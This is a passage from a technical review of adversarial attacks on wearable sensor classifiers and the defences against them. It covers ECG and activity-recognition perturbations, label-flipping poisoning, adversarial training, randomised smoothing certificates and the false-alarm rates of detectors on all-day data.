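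Another check, which needs no physics, is to train several classifiers that each ignore one sensor and compare their predictions with the full classifier's. If an attacker has altered only the ECG, the classifier that ignores the ECG receives only clean data, so no perturbation of the ECG can change its prediction. The defender raises an alarm when a classifier's prediction differs from the full classifier's, and suspects the sensor which that classifier ignores.

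This check raises false alarms whenever classifiers make different mistakes on clean data. If two classifiers are each right 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 11% of clean windows. Their mistakes would probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but making eight comparisons for eight sensors would raise it.

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* recommends checks between sensors but tests none. The researchers base the recommendation on how poorly perturbations transfer. A perturbation designed for one accelerometer succeeded 28% to 42% of the time on another accelerometer, and one designed for the ECG succeeded only 2.8% of the time on other sensors. These rates measure whether a perturbation still fools the classifier when the attacker moves it to another sensor, not whether a defender would notice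 that two sensors disagree. An attacker who controls both sensors can compute a separate perturbation for each.

Before STAR-RL, Kurniawan and colleagues had developed a method for identifying altered sensors, which Kurniawan mentions in the STAR-RL preprint. Running that method on STAR-RL's perturbations would have been a natural test of the stealth claim, but the preprint includes no such experiment. Tharayil and colleagues built and tested a phone detector that checks motion sensors against each other, but they did not test it against adversarial perturbations.

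### Triggers that change with every window

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds examples containing a particular pattern, the trigger, to the training data and gives them a chosen label. The trained network works normally except when a window contains the trigger, in which case it returns that label. A defender can therefore look for the attack in the training data, in the network or in incoming windows.

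Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, use backdoor terminology for an attack that leaves the classifier unmodified. They train the classifier on clean data, and a second network, the generator, computes a different "trigger" for each window of sensor data at test time. These triggers are adversarial perturbations, so only the incoming windows contain traces of the attack.

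The generator learns by minimising the usual sum of a classification loss and a size penalty, the squared L2 norm of δ. It then produces δ in one pass, without a new search for each window. Chathoth and Lee describe the attack as black-box, with access only to the classifier's output label. However, their training procedure follows the gradient of the loss, which requires more than a label because a label doesn't change smoothly with the input. They don't explain how the attacker gets this gradient.

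They tested the attack on two activity datasets, MotionSense (24 people) and UCI HAR (30 people), and on a gait dataset of 118 people, where the classifier decides whether two recordings of walking come from the same person. Each cell in this table gives the success rate and then the average absolute change per reading:

| Perturbation | Gait | MotionSense | UCI HAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, between −1 and 1 | 7%, 0.50 | 20%, 0.50 | 67%, 0.50 |
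| Fixed at ±1 | 39%, 1.00 | 72%, 1.00 | 67%, 1.00 |
| Fixed at ±5 | 84%, 5.00 | 81%, 5.00 | 72%, 5.00 |
| Some readings set to zero | 14%, 1.92 | 3%, 0.61 | 2%, 0.28 |
| Generator | 91%, 0.22 | 98%, 0.08 | 97%, 0.09 |

The generator succeeded most often and made the smallest changes. But the alternatives were crude and used no information about the classifier, so a comparison with PGD or C&W would have been more informative. The figure of 0.08 for MotionSense applies to only one of the six target activities. For the other five, the average change was 0.18 to 0.20.

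Chathoth and Lee also measure stealth by the average percentage change, which was 12%, 17% and 26% for the generator on the three datasets. They divide each change by the clean reading, so readings close to zero produce very large percentages. The same fixed change of ±1 came to 50% on MotionSense and 472% on UCI HAR. A low percentage is therefore hard to interpret, and percentages from different datasets are not comparable.

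The perturbations were small only when the generator could learn from the classifier's training data. In a more realistic test, Chathoth and Lee trained the generator on separate data. Success rates on the two activity datasets stayed at 95% or higher, but the average change grew to between 0.53 and 0.77 on MotionSense and between 0.56 and 0.74 on UCI HAR. These changes are larger than those of the random perturbation, which succeeded 67% of the time on UCI HAR. On the gait dataset, the success rate also fell, to 81% with the most training data and 54% with the least.

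### Why backdoor defences missed the triggers

Chathoth and Lee conclude that standard defences are largely ineffective against the attack. Two of the three defences they tried were designed for planted backdoors. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero to try to remove the connections that respond to a trigger. It left the attack's success rate on UCI HAR at 98%, which is unsurprising because the network contained no planted backdoor.

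Activation clustering looks for a backdoor in the values that a network computes internally. Chathoth and Lee took the last hidden layer's values for all windows that the UCI HAR classifier assigned to the target activity, reduced them to two dimensions and divided them into two clusters. Both clusters mixed clean and perturbed windows. The last hidden layer may be a poor place to look because the classifier computes its label directly from these values, so a perturbation that produces the target label has to make them resemble the target activity's values in the respects that determine the label. Still, detectors for EEG attacks have found useful traces in the last layer after training on windows labelled as clean or perturbed, and clustering doesn't use such labels.

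For the third defence, Chathoth and Lee retrained the gait classifier on perturbed examples. It then correctly classified 94.12% of the original generator's examples. When they trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded 87% of the time, down from 91%.

Chathoth and Lee also argue that the attack is stealthy because every window gets its own trigger. This rules out searching for one repeated pattern, but FGSM, PGD and C&W also compute a new perturbation for each window, and detectors have caught all three. The retrained classifier's success against the old generator suggests that the generator's perturbations shared features that a classifier can learn. A detector might learn these features too, but Chathoth and Lee did not train one on the signals.

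### Wrong labels in the training data

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* considers a system that collects training data from volunteers' phones. A dishonest volunteer can submit genuine recordings of walking labeled "standing". The researchers flipped randomly chosen labels in UCI HAR and trained four kinds of classifier on the altered data. Flipping 1% of the labels had almost no effect. Flipping 5% reduced the accuracy of a simple neural network from 94% to 77%, while accuracy fell less for two methods that combine many decision trees. With 15% flipped, the researchers considered all four classifiers useless.

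Because every reading is genuine, the defender has to look for readings that don't fit their labels. The proposed defence needs a small set of trusted recordings, for instance from filmed sessions. For each new window, it finds the K most similar trusted windows and replaces the submitted label with the most common label among them.

This defence replaces every submitted label, so an attacker gains nothing by lying about one, and it also corrects honest mistakes. But if a volunteer walks in an unusual way, the nearest trusted windows may come from another activity, and the defence will then replace a correct label with a wrong one.

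### Can a language model find the wrong labels?

Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, tried to avoid needing a large trusted set. They gave a language model a stretch of sensor readings with its label and asked whether the label was wrong and, if so, what it should be. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on MotionSense and two similar datasets, HHAR and WISDM. Each dataset has six activities, which makes 30 possible pairs of correct and wrong labels, and the researchers report one result for each pair.

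These are the results without any labelled examples in the prompt, in the order MotionSense, HHAR and WISDM:

| Model | Wrong labels flagged | Flagged labels corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 90%, 83%, 97% | 20%, 28%, 13% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, 97%, 100% | 97%, 90%, 83% |
| Gemini | 90%, 93%, 97% | 26%, 32%, 16% |

Every label in the test was wrong, so the first column can't show that the models detected anything. A program that always answered "wrong" would score 100%. Mithsara and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only poisoned samples, so they have no false-positive rate.

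The second column is more informative. Once a model has rejected the given label, five activities remain, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Gemini did little better than chance, and on WISDM they did worse. Their high rates in the first column may reflect a tendency to answer "wrong" more than an understanding of the readings. GPT-4 usually named the true activity, so it must have drawn information from the readings.

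Labelled examples made a large difference. With three examples of each activity in the prompt, all three language models flagged and corrected every label. A conventional nearest-neighbour classifier also made perfect corrections on MotionSense and HHAR, but it was trained on 40,915 samples per activity, so the language models' advantage was needing far fewer labelled examples.

The same approach might help against adversarial perturbations. A perturbed window of walking that a classifier labels "sitting" is, for a second model, much like a genuine window with a flipped label. If the perturbation does not also fool the second model, the mismatch between the labels would reveal the attack. Testing this would require both altered signals and clean windows with correct labels, and the experiments by Mithsara and colleagues included neither.

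## What protects a classifier when the perturbation goes undetected?

A classifier can still give the right answer when a perturbation goes undetected. A defender can filter the input, train the classifier on perturbed signals, change its design, or prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's output. All four may lower clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed windows that the classifier labels correctly.

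### Filtering the input

A low-pass filter keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. The simplest is a moving average, which replaces each reading with the mean of itself and its neighbours. If a perturbation changes sign from reading to reading, its values largely cancel in the average. A slow perturbation has almost the same value at neighbouring readings, so the average preserves it.

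This table shows the effect of a five-reading moving average on the perturbations from the earlier worked example, at 50 readings a second:

| Perturbation | Energy left after filtering |
| --- | --- |
| Sign alternates at every reading | 4% |
| Independent signs | 20% |
| Sign flips every 5 readings | 36% |
| Sign flips every 25 readings | 87% |
| 1 Hz sine | 97% |

The filter is most effective against the rough perturbations that a smoothness test would detect anyway. It does little against a smooth ECG perturbation or the slow perturbations in the single-sensor attacks on MHEALTH. It should be more effective against the attack by Gu and colleagues, because that attack removes low frequencies from the perturbation.

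Filtering also removes part of the genuine signal. The fundamental frequency of the QRS complex is about 10 Hz. At 50 readings a second, this moving average completely removes a 10 Hz wave, but at 500 readings a second it keeps 97% of the wave's energy. A classifier may lose accuracy on filtered signals unless the defender retrains it on them.

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023) tested whether filtering could serve as a defence because they thought existing detectors performed poorly and failed to generalise across attacks. In *On the Effects of Filtering Methods on Adversarial Timeseries Data*, they applied four simple filters to clean and perturbed single-channel series from five datasets and compared the filters' benefits.

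A filter that stopped FGSM or PGD could still fail against an attacker who knows the filter and includes it in the gradient calculation. This is easy for a moving average because it is linear. Han and colleagues did something similar when they built smoothing into their ECG attack, although their aim was to hide the perturbation from clinicians.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the correct label to perturbed windows. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, write the goal as a min-max problem, which in this notation is

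min over w of the average of [ max over δ of J(x + δ, y; w) ], with d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Here w stands for the network's parameters, J is the loss, and d measures the distance between the original and altered windows. The attacker looks for the perturbation with the highest loss (the inner maximisation), and the defender adjusts the parameters to lower that loss (the outer minimisation). In practice, training alternates between the two steps, so each update of the network also requires an attack on it.

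Wiedeman and Wang measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on clean and attacked ECGs, using ensembles of networks whose outputs they averaged. On single-lead recordings, it raised accuracy under PGD with a limit of 50 from 2.81% to 53.34%, while clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. On 12-lead recordings, clean accuracy fell from 80.28% to 58.37%, while accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.05 on that dataset's scale rose only from 13.46% to 21.75%. The attacks had white-box access to every network in the ensemble, so these gains do not depend on keeping the networks secret.

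Adversarial training can also greatly reduce accuracy on motion data. In the doctoral thesis *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, Belkhouja (2024) reports that training on FGSM and PGD examples lowered an activity classifier's accuracy on WISDM from 93% to 78%.

### Could the training examples have the wrong labels?

Belkhouja attributes the loss on WISDM to how adversarial training labels its examples. Each altered window keeps the original's label, on the assumption that a small perturbation does not change the activity. But windows from different activities can be close together.

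Suppose a walking window and a stair-climbing window are 2 apart in L2 norm, and the attack used in training can change a window by up to 1.2 in that norm. The window halfway between them is 1 from each, so it could appear in training with both labels. With a limit of 2, the attack could turn the walking window into an exact copy of the stair-climbing one, still labeled as walking.

The inner maximisation can make this conflict more likely. It searches for inputs that give a high loss on the label "walking", and a good classifier should have a high loss on that label when the input is real stair climbing. As training removes the classifier's other weaknesses, real examples of other activities may make up more of what the search finds.

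Belkhouja and Doppa's experiments support this. Training on FGSM, PGD or C&W examples tended to lower clean accuracy, but training on examples from TSA-STAT, their attack that preserves statistical features, did not. Training on TSA-STAT examples raised one network's clean accuracy from 90% to 97% on a dataset of simulated control charts, and another's from 83% to 96% on the chlorine measurements.

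These results fit the objection but do not prove it. TSA-STAT examples may have helped by adding useful variety to the training data. Wiedeman and Wang attribute the loss on 12-lead ECGs to the limited capacity of their networks, which had to learn a more complicated boundary between classes in a larger input. The loss on single-lead ECGs was only half a point, so training with norm-limited perturbations does not always cause a large loss. A direct test would check whether the perturbed training windows still belong to their original classes. Pialla and colleagues did a rough version of this check and found that perturbed examples usually kept their class on most datasets, although the perturbations came from attacks on ordinary classifiers.

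### Training with a distance that allows for timing

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa respond to the objection by changing d. Their method, RO-TS, uses a relative of dynamic time warping. DTW uses only the alignment path with the smallest total distance, but RO-TS combines all the paths:

k = Σ exp(−dπ / ν)

D = −ν · log k

The sum runs over every path π, dπ is the distance along that path, and ν controls how much the longer paths count. If there are only two paths, with distances of 1 and 2, DTW gives 1. The new distance is 0.69 with ν = 1, and 1.00 to two decimals with ν = 0.1. The new distance approaches DTW as ν shrinks, but changes smoothly with the readings, which makes it easier to use in training.

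RO-TS then replaces the hard limit in the min-max problem with a penalty. The inner attacker maximises the loss minus λ times D, so the penalty is small for a short delay and large for a change that realignment cannot undo. The classifier should therefore learn to tolerate variations in timing, which suits activity recognition better than ECG diagnosis.

Summing over all the paths takes time proportional to the square of the window's length. Belkhouja and colleagues instead sample a fixed number of paths at each step and keep a running average of the estimates, so the time grows only in proportion to the length. They need the running average because a random sample of paths can estimate k without bias, but the gradient of that estimate's logarithm is still biased.

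In experiments on public benchmarks, RO-TS produced more robust classifiers than earlier adversarial training methods, and the alignment distance worked better than the L2 norm. The RO-TS paper also proves how quickly the algorithm approaches the best attainable worst-case loss, but this theorem does not guarantee how the trained classifier will label a particular window.

### A network that limits changes

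A classifier is also harder to fool if small changes in its input can cause only small changes in its output. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. Chen and colleagues built an ECG classifier whose final layers have a constant of 1. Each unit in those layers calculates

u = ‖z − w‖∞ + b

where z is the unit's input, w and b are learned parameters, and the norm is the largest absolute difference between an entry of z and the matching entry of w. If no entry of z changes by more than 0.1, then u can't change by more than 0.1 either, and the same holds for a stack of such layers. The label is therefore safe from a change of this size if its score leads every other score by more than 0.2.

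This guarantee applies only to the final layers. The convolutional layers before them are unconstrained, so a small change in the ECG could become a large change in z. To limit this growth, Chen and colleagues added a small auxiliary classifier that learns weights for how important each internal feature is to each diagnosis. The network uses these weights to suppress features that rarely matter for clean recordings but perturbations often activate. They also used a form of adversarial training.

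Against PGD on single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH dataset, accuracy was as follows:

| L-infinity limit | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the smooth attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (clean) | 92.44% | 92.44% |
| 0.1 | 85.26% | 89.63% |
| 0.2 | 53.28% | 83.58% |
| 0.3 | 23.24% | 78.17% |

These figures are more informative than the paper's headline score of 91.03% under PGD. Chen and colleagues define that score as clean accuracy times average accuracy across the perturbation sizes. Clean accuracy is 92.44%, so the score couldn't exceed 85.5% even if PGD had no effect, and the accuracies in the table give a score of about 61%.

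How much the defences reduce clean accuracy is unclear because the paper doesn't report clean accuracy for the same network without them. It cites undefended networks that reached 98% to 99% on five MIT-BIH classes, but the test sets may not be comparable.

Results on a second dataset, of 12-lead ECGs, suggest that PGD was too weak to test the network properly. PGD left accuracy at 74.67% with a limit of 0.1, yet a momentum version of BIM reduced it to 61.33% with a limit of 0.01. Every perturbation within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so the strongest attack at 0.1 would leave accuracy no higher than 61.33%. Under the smooth attack, accuracy even rose slightly, from 84.89% to 86.44%, as the limit grew.

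The design of the final layers may explain why PGD struggled. The largest difference usually comes from a single entry of z, so each unit's gradient is zero for every other entry and gives the attack little direction. Wiedeman and Wang note that early defences that obscured the gradient stopped only weak attackers. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack designed for their network, such as one that replaces the maximum with a smoother function when calculating gradients.

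### Ensembles that rely on different features

Wiedeman and Wang use a method called decorrelation to make the networks in an ensemble rely on different features. During training, the method adds a penalty when a linear formula can accurately predict one network's last hidden layer from another's. This added only about 10 minutes to a training time of nearly six hours per network.

These are their results for single-lead ECGs:

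| Ensemble | Clean | PGD, limit 10 | PGD, limit 50 | PGD, limit 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 83.82% | 66.82% | 2.81% | 0.82% |
| Decorrelated | 84.41% | 68.23% | 15.12% | 3.52% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.35% | 78.55% | 53.34% | 9.61% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.07% | 76.79% | 58.62% | 23.68% |

Decorrelation did not reduce accuracy on clean recordings, but it gave much less protection than adversarial training. Combining the two worked best against strong attacks but lowered accuracy on clean recordings by nearly four percentage points. Decorrelation alone gave no protection on 12-lead ECGs.

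Even the ordinary ensemble resisted small perturbations fairly well. The smooth attack with a limit of 10 changed 74% of the correct labels from Han and colleagues' single network, but the ordinary ensemble was right on 68.93% of recordings under that attack. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that fooling several networks at once is harder than fooling one.

They also gave different frequency bands of the signal to different networks. This did not improve accuracy under attack, but combined with decorrelation it made the ensemble's uncertainty a better guide to its mistakes. They scored each ensemble on how often it was either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over many thresholds for certainty. With a PGD limit of 50, the combination scored 67.72% and the ordinary ensemble 17.49%. They did not design the attacks to keep the uncertainty low.

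### Ensembles from a single classifier

The defence in Belkhouja's thesis, Dynamic Ensembles for Error Detection (DEED), needs no retraining. It suits an attacker who controls only some of the channels:

1. Rank the channels by how much the classifier's accuracy falls when their readings are set to zero.
2. For each new window, keep a random selection of channels, favouring the important ones, and set the rest to zero.
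3. Run the classifier on the result, and repeat with other selections, up to 30 times.
4. Take the most common label. If it differs from the label for the full window, report an error.

Belkhouja tested DEED on two activity datasets among others: PAMAP2, with 36 channels, and Opportunity, with 107. The table compares the accuracy of the majority label with that of an adversarially trained classifier:

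| Share of channels attacked | PAMAP2, DEED | PAMAP2, adversarial training | Opportunity, DEED | Opportunity, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| 20% | 97.04% | 70% | 98.02% | 81% |
| 30% | 92.3% | 71% | 92.5% | 75% |
| 35% | 87.4% | 72% | 87.8% | 72% |

DEED's accuracy was also 100% with no channels attacked, but the evaluation appears to include only windows that the original classifier had labelled correctly, so this score does not show that the classifier is perfect. DEED's error reports were less reliable than its labels. With 35% of channels attacked, only 61% of the errors it reported on PAMAP2 were real.

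The tests gave the defender two advantages. Belkhouja kept slightly more channels than were under attack, but a real defender would not know how many were under attack. The attacker also had only black-box access and designed the perturbations on an imitation classifier, whose most important channels could differ from the original's.

An attacker with white-box access could calculate the true ranking and alter the channels that DEED favours. In the thesis's five-channel example, the least important channel has a dropout probability of 0.797 and the most important 0.007, so altering the most important one would affect almost every vote. Belkhouja did not test such an adaptive attack. DEED also took 15 to 17 times as much computing time on a phone with 20 votes per window.

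### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation of a given kind can change the label, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. Experiments, by contrast, can only show that particular attacks failed. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes randomised smoothing as the strongest certification method at the time.

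The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a window, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning label has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) credits the formula to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

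Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "walking". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.64. The guarantee works because a perturbation only moves the centre of the noise, and the noisy copies of the original and altered windows still overlap. After a perturbation of size r, the share of "walking" labels is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r / 0.5)

For r = 0.3, this is 75%, so the prediction is still "walking". It falls to 50% at r = 0.64, and the guarantee does not hold for larger r.

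A radius of 0.64 is small for a long window with many channels. Spread evenly over the 11,500 readings of Kurniawan's MHEALTH windows, it allows a change of only 0.006 standard deviations per reading. C&W, the attack with the smallest perturbations in Kurniawan's comparison, had a mean L2 norm of 5.32. Certifying a perturbation of that size at p = 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.15 on every reading, which would obscure the movement. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the windows harder to classify, which lowers both p and clean accuracy.

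The defender has to estimate p by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the signal. Suppose the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of overstating the radius. If 100 copies all get the same label, the defender can conclude only that p is at least 0.933, which gives an R of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, R is 1.23. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* names slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) combines smoothing with an ensemble built from a single network to improve smoothing's performance on time series.

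The certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, even a smooth one that a detector would miss. Attacks that change the timing of a signal, such as DTW-AR, often fall outside it. Even delaying the earlier toy signal by one reading produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.83.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) uses a different distance, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one series would have to move along the time axis to produce the other, so a short delay counts as a small change. The paper adapts an image smoothing method for this distance to time series and tests it against its own attack, but only on single-channel series. A wearable would also need a certificate for shifts that affect several sensors together.

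### A bound on statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa developed a certificate to go with TSA-STAT. It is meant to guarantee that the label stays the same as long as no channel's mean changes by more than a single bound, δ. They add that bounds for other statistical features follow from the bound on the mean.

Their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to copies of the window and classifies them. One set of copies gets noise centred on zero, and the other gets noise with a shifted mean. If the most common label differs between the two sets, the algorithm gives no certificate. If it is the same, the algorithm calculates a bound, δ, from the probabilities of the two most common labels, or uses the tested shift as δ when every copy with shifted noise gets the same label. On WISDM, about 28% of test windows received a bound of at least 1.

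The proof covers less than the promised guarantee. It compares two noise distributions that differ only in their means, so it covers only a constant offset in each channel, and only for the most common label over many noisy copies of a window. It does not cover every altered window with a similar mean. A useful classifier could hardly meet that broader guarantee, because it would have to give the same label to a walking window and a running window with the same channel means.

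The formula for the bound also appears to contain an error. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ and means that differ by μ, the divergence is

(α / 2) · μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

where α is the order of the divergence. A given shift is therefore harder to recognise in stronger noise. The published derivation uses Σ instead of its inverse, which reverses that relationship and makes the bounds shrink as the noise grows. The published bounds, including the 28% on WISDM, would have to be recalculated.

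Even with a corrected formula, the proof would not cover any nonzero perturbation that averages zero in every channel. Delaying a pulse within the window leaves the mean unchanged, as does adding a whole number of sine-wave cycles. TSA-STAT, the attack that the certificate was designed to accompany, also changes the signal's shape while keeping the mean almost constant, so the certificate does not protect against it.

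## Would a detector work on a device worn all day?

Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of clean and perturbed windows. A watch worn all day records almost only clean windows, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

### How many alarms would be real?

A device that divides the day into separate ten-second windows makes 8,640 decisions. Suppose an attacker alters one window a day, and the detector flags 97% of perturbed windows and 1% of clean ones. On average it raises 0.97 real alarms and 86.4 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

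0.97 / (0.97 + 86.4) ≈ 1.1%

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one window in 8,900 for half of the alarms to be real. The one-class SVMs used in the entropy and recurrence-plot detectors treat about a tenth of clean training data as outliers. At that rate, a day of clean data would produce about 864 false alarms.

An alarm is more likely to be real when the attack lasts longer. An hour-long attack alters 360 windows, which would give 349 real alarms and 83 false ones over the day. But most devices are presumably not under attack on most days. If one device in a thousand is attacked for an hour on a given day, only 0.4% of that day's alarms from all thousand devices are real.

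Computer security has the same problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) restates Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), researchers looking for malicious computer commands got far more false positives than they expected. They preferred having analysts sift through false alarms to setting a stricter threshold that could miss real attacks, but someone wearing a watch has no analysts to do this.

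Many studies report only an AUC, which can hide this problem. The best average AUC for the EEG detectors was 90%. If the scores of clean and perturbed windows follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches about 30% of perturbed windows at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 3% at a false-positive rate of one in 8,900.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the device responds. Silently discarding 86 windows a day loses about 14 minutes of data, which hardly matters for a step counter, but sending the wearer 86 warnings a day would make the detector useless.

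### Combining evidence across windows

A device could wait for three flagged windows in a row before raising an alarm. If false positives were independent, three in a row would occur about once every four months. The detector would still catch 91% of attacks that last exactly three windows (0.97³), though it would miss every shorter one.

False positives are unlikely to be independent, because their causes last. A bus ride that makes one window look suspicious will probably do the same to the next. This table keeps the overall false-positive rate at 1% and varies the chance that one false positive leads straight to another:

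| Chance that the next window is also a false positive | Runs of false positives a day | Runs of three or more a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 86 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 78 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 43 | 11 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 |

At 50%, the rule leaves 11 false alarms a day instead of one every four months, and at 90% it removes hardly any of the runs. Overlapping windows make the problem worse. In Kurniawan's setup, a ten-second window starts every second, so a single knock against a table appears in about ten consecutive windows.

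Longer windows are another way to combine evidence. In *Hi-OSCAR*, McCarthy, Quirijnen and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that also detects activities absent from its training data. On three such activities, the average AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77 when the window increased from five to ten seconds. Some of the gain may come from the larger network they used for the longer windows.

### Unfamiliar activities

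Training data cover a handful of activities, but a day contains many more. *Exploring the Impact of the NULL Class on In-the-Wild Human Activity Recognition* notes that most of what people do in a day is irrelevant to an activity recognition system. A detector trained only on clean data may flag all of this irrelevant activity as adversarial.

McCarthy and colleagues recorded 19 activities with sensors on the lower back and forearm. They trained a classifier with one activity left out at a time, then tested it on people whose data they had also left out. They scored each window of sensor data by how uncertain the classifier was. Dragging a 34 kg punching bag got a higher score than a familiar activity 90% of the time, but running did so only 30% of the time, probably because the classifier mistook it for a similar activity. An attack detector based on this score would tend to raise false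 alarms when the wearer dragged something heavy.

The same experiment gives a rough measure of false alarms on familiar activities. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar windows, the published errors imply that the system wrongly flagged 27% of familiar windows when the unfamiliar activity was dragging and 87% when it was running. This follows the paper's definition of a false positive, but another passage treats the familiar activities as the positive class, which would make these percentages the shares of unfamiliar windows that the system accepted. Either way, both rates are thousands of times higher than one in 8,900.

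Boyer, Burns and Whyne (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection of Human Activity Recognition with Smartwatch Inertial Sensors*, tested detection in conditions closer to daily use. Twenty healthy people wore a smartwatch during shoulder exercises and then for at least three hours of unrelated activity. A nearest-neighbour method using simple statistics, such as the median and standard deviation, distinguished the exercises from the other activity better than neural networks did. But the researchers cut the unrelated recordings to the length of the exercises, so the data contained about equal amounts of each. They also removed or re-recorded sections with artefacts, which a deployed detector would have to handle.

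Ordinary actions can also look anomalous. *AnomaSense* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) trained a network to reconstruct quiet wrist movements and treated a large reconstruction error as an anomaly. Each anomaly switches on a microphone, because actions such as setting down a mug or hitting a ball make sounds that help to identify them. In scripted sessions, 86% of the anomalies coincided with a sound. If a similar network were used to detect attacks, each of these actions could cause a false alarm.

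### A new wearer or a moved sensor

People move differently enough that a classifier trained on some people is less accurate on others. Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained networks on half the people in each of three datasets, then compared accuracy on those people with accuracy on the other half. It fell from 99.7% to 66.6% on MHEALTH, from 81.5% to 61.4% on UCI HAR, and from 81.7% to 25.3% on Daily Log, which seven people recorded during their normal routines. A detector that compares several classifiers' outputs would probably find many disagreements on a new wearer, because each classifier makes more mistakes.

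Putting the same device on differently can lower accuracy just as much. Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, used a dataset in which 17 people wore nine sensor units, first with every unit in its intended place and then with three units that they had attached themselves. A classifier trained on the first recording correctly labelled only 54.7% of windows in the second, for people who were not in its training data. *AI-Driven Smart Sportswear for Real-Time Fitness Monitoring Using Textile Strain Sensors* (2025) found that even moving a shirt's strain sensors sideways by 10 millimetres lowered accuracy by 6.1% in a test with three people.

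A sensor that moves out of place stays there until the wearer adjusts it, so the detector can wrongly flag every window for hours. Waiting for several flagged windows before raising an alarm doesn't prevent these false alarms.

Tang's remedy, REFIT, could help a detector tell a moved sensor from an attack. It compares simple statistics of the wearer's data, such as the average direction of gravity, with those of the training data. It then tries the 24 ways a box-shaped unit can fit its strap and picks the rotation that matches best. Correcting the rotation and updating the network's normalisation raised accuracy from 54.7% to 95.5%. If one fixed rotation removes most of the mismatch, the sensor has more likely been turned than attacked, because an adversarial perturbation changes from window to window. Tang's experiments cover several kinds of natural and simulated shift but no adversarial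 perturbations.

The physical checks between sensors should also be less sensitive to changes in how the unit sits. Turning the unit changes the axes of the accelerometer and gyroscope together, so the total acceleration at rest is still 1 g and the equation that links rotation to gravity still holds. The same is true when a loose strap lets the unit slide, because both sensors record the slide. The jolts do enlarge the residuals, however.

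### Illness

Illness is a harder case because it can change the signal in ways that resemble a perturbation but are also what the device is meant to find. Venton and colleagues describe how atrial fibrillation adds small irregular waves to the ECG. A detector trained on ECGs from healthy hearts might flag these waves as tampering. If the device then discarded that window, it would lose the evidence needed for a diagnosis.

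More varied training data should reduce such mistakes. Venton and colleagues found that a diagnostic network trained on noisy ECGs lost less than 0.05 in F1 when tested on clean ones, a much smaller drop than when they trained on clean ECGs and tested on noisy ones. They did not test an attack detector, but one could also learn from recordings of illness and movement. However, a detector that accepts more variation as normal also gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

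### Attacking without the wearer's data

An attacker without access to the classifier can design a perturbation on another classifier and hope it transfers. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested this with accelerometer data scaled to between −1 and 1. They measured how often a perturbation designed on a source classifier fooled a target classifier, and made the two differ in four ways.

Untargeted attacks generally transferred well between different kinds of classifier trained on the same data. Perturbations made with BIM on a neural network fooled five other kinds of classifier 84% to 90% of the time on UCI HAR and 52% to 80% on Daily Log. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, it succeeded only 25% to 42% of the time on UCI HAR and 0.1% to 6% on Daily Log. Untargeted C&W attacks were an exception. They fooled the source network on every UCI HAR window but the other classifiers on only 7% to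 44%, because C&W perturbations barely cross the source network's decision boundary and other classifiers' boundaries are usually in different places.

Untargeted attacks still transferred well between classifiers trained on separate groups of people in the MHEALTH and UCI HAR datasets, but less well in Daily Log. Targeted attacks mostly failed.

**Different body positions.** These results varied most:

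| Source and target position | Untargeted success on target | Targeted success on target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrist to chest | over 90% at best | up to 80% |
| Chest to ankle | 0% to 40% | almost 0% |
| Ankle to wrist | up to 98% | 0% |

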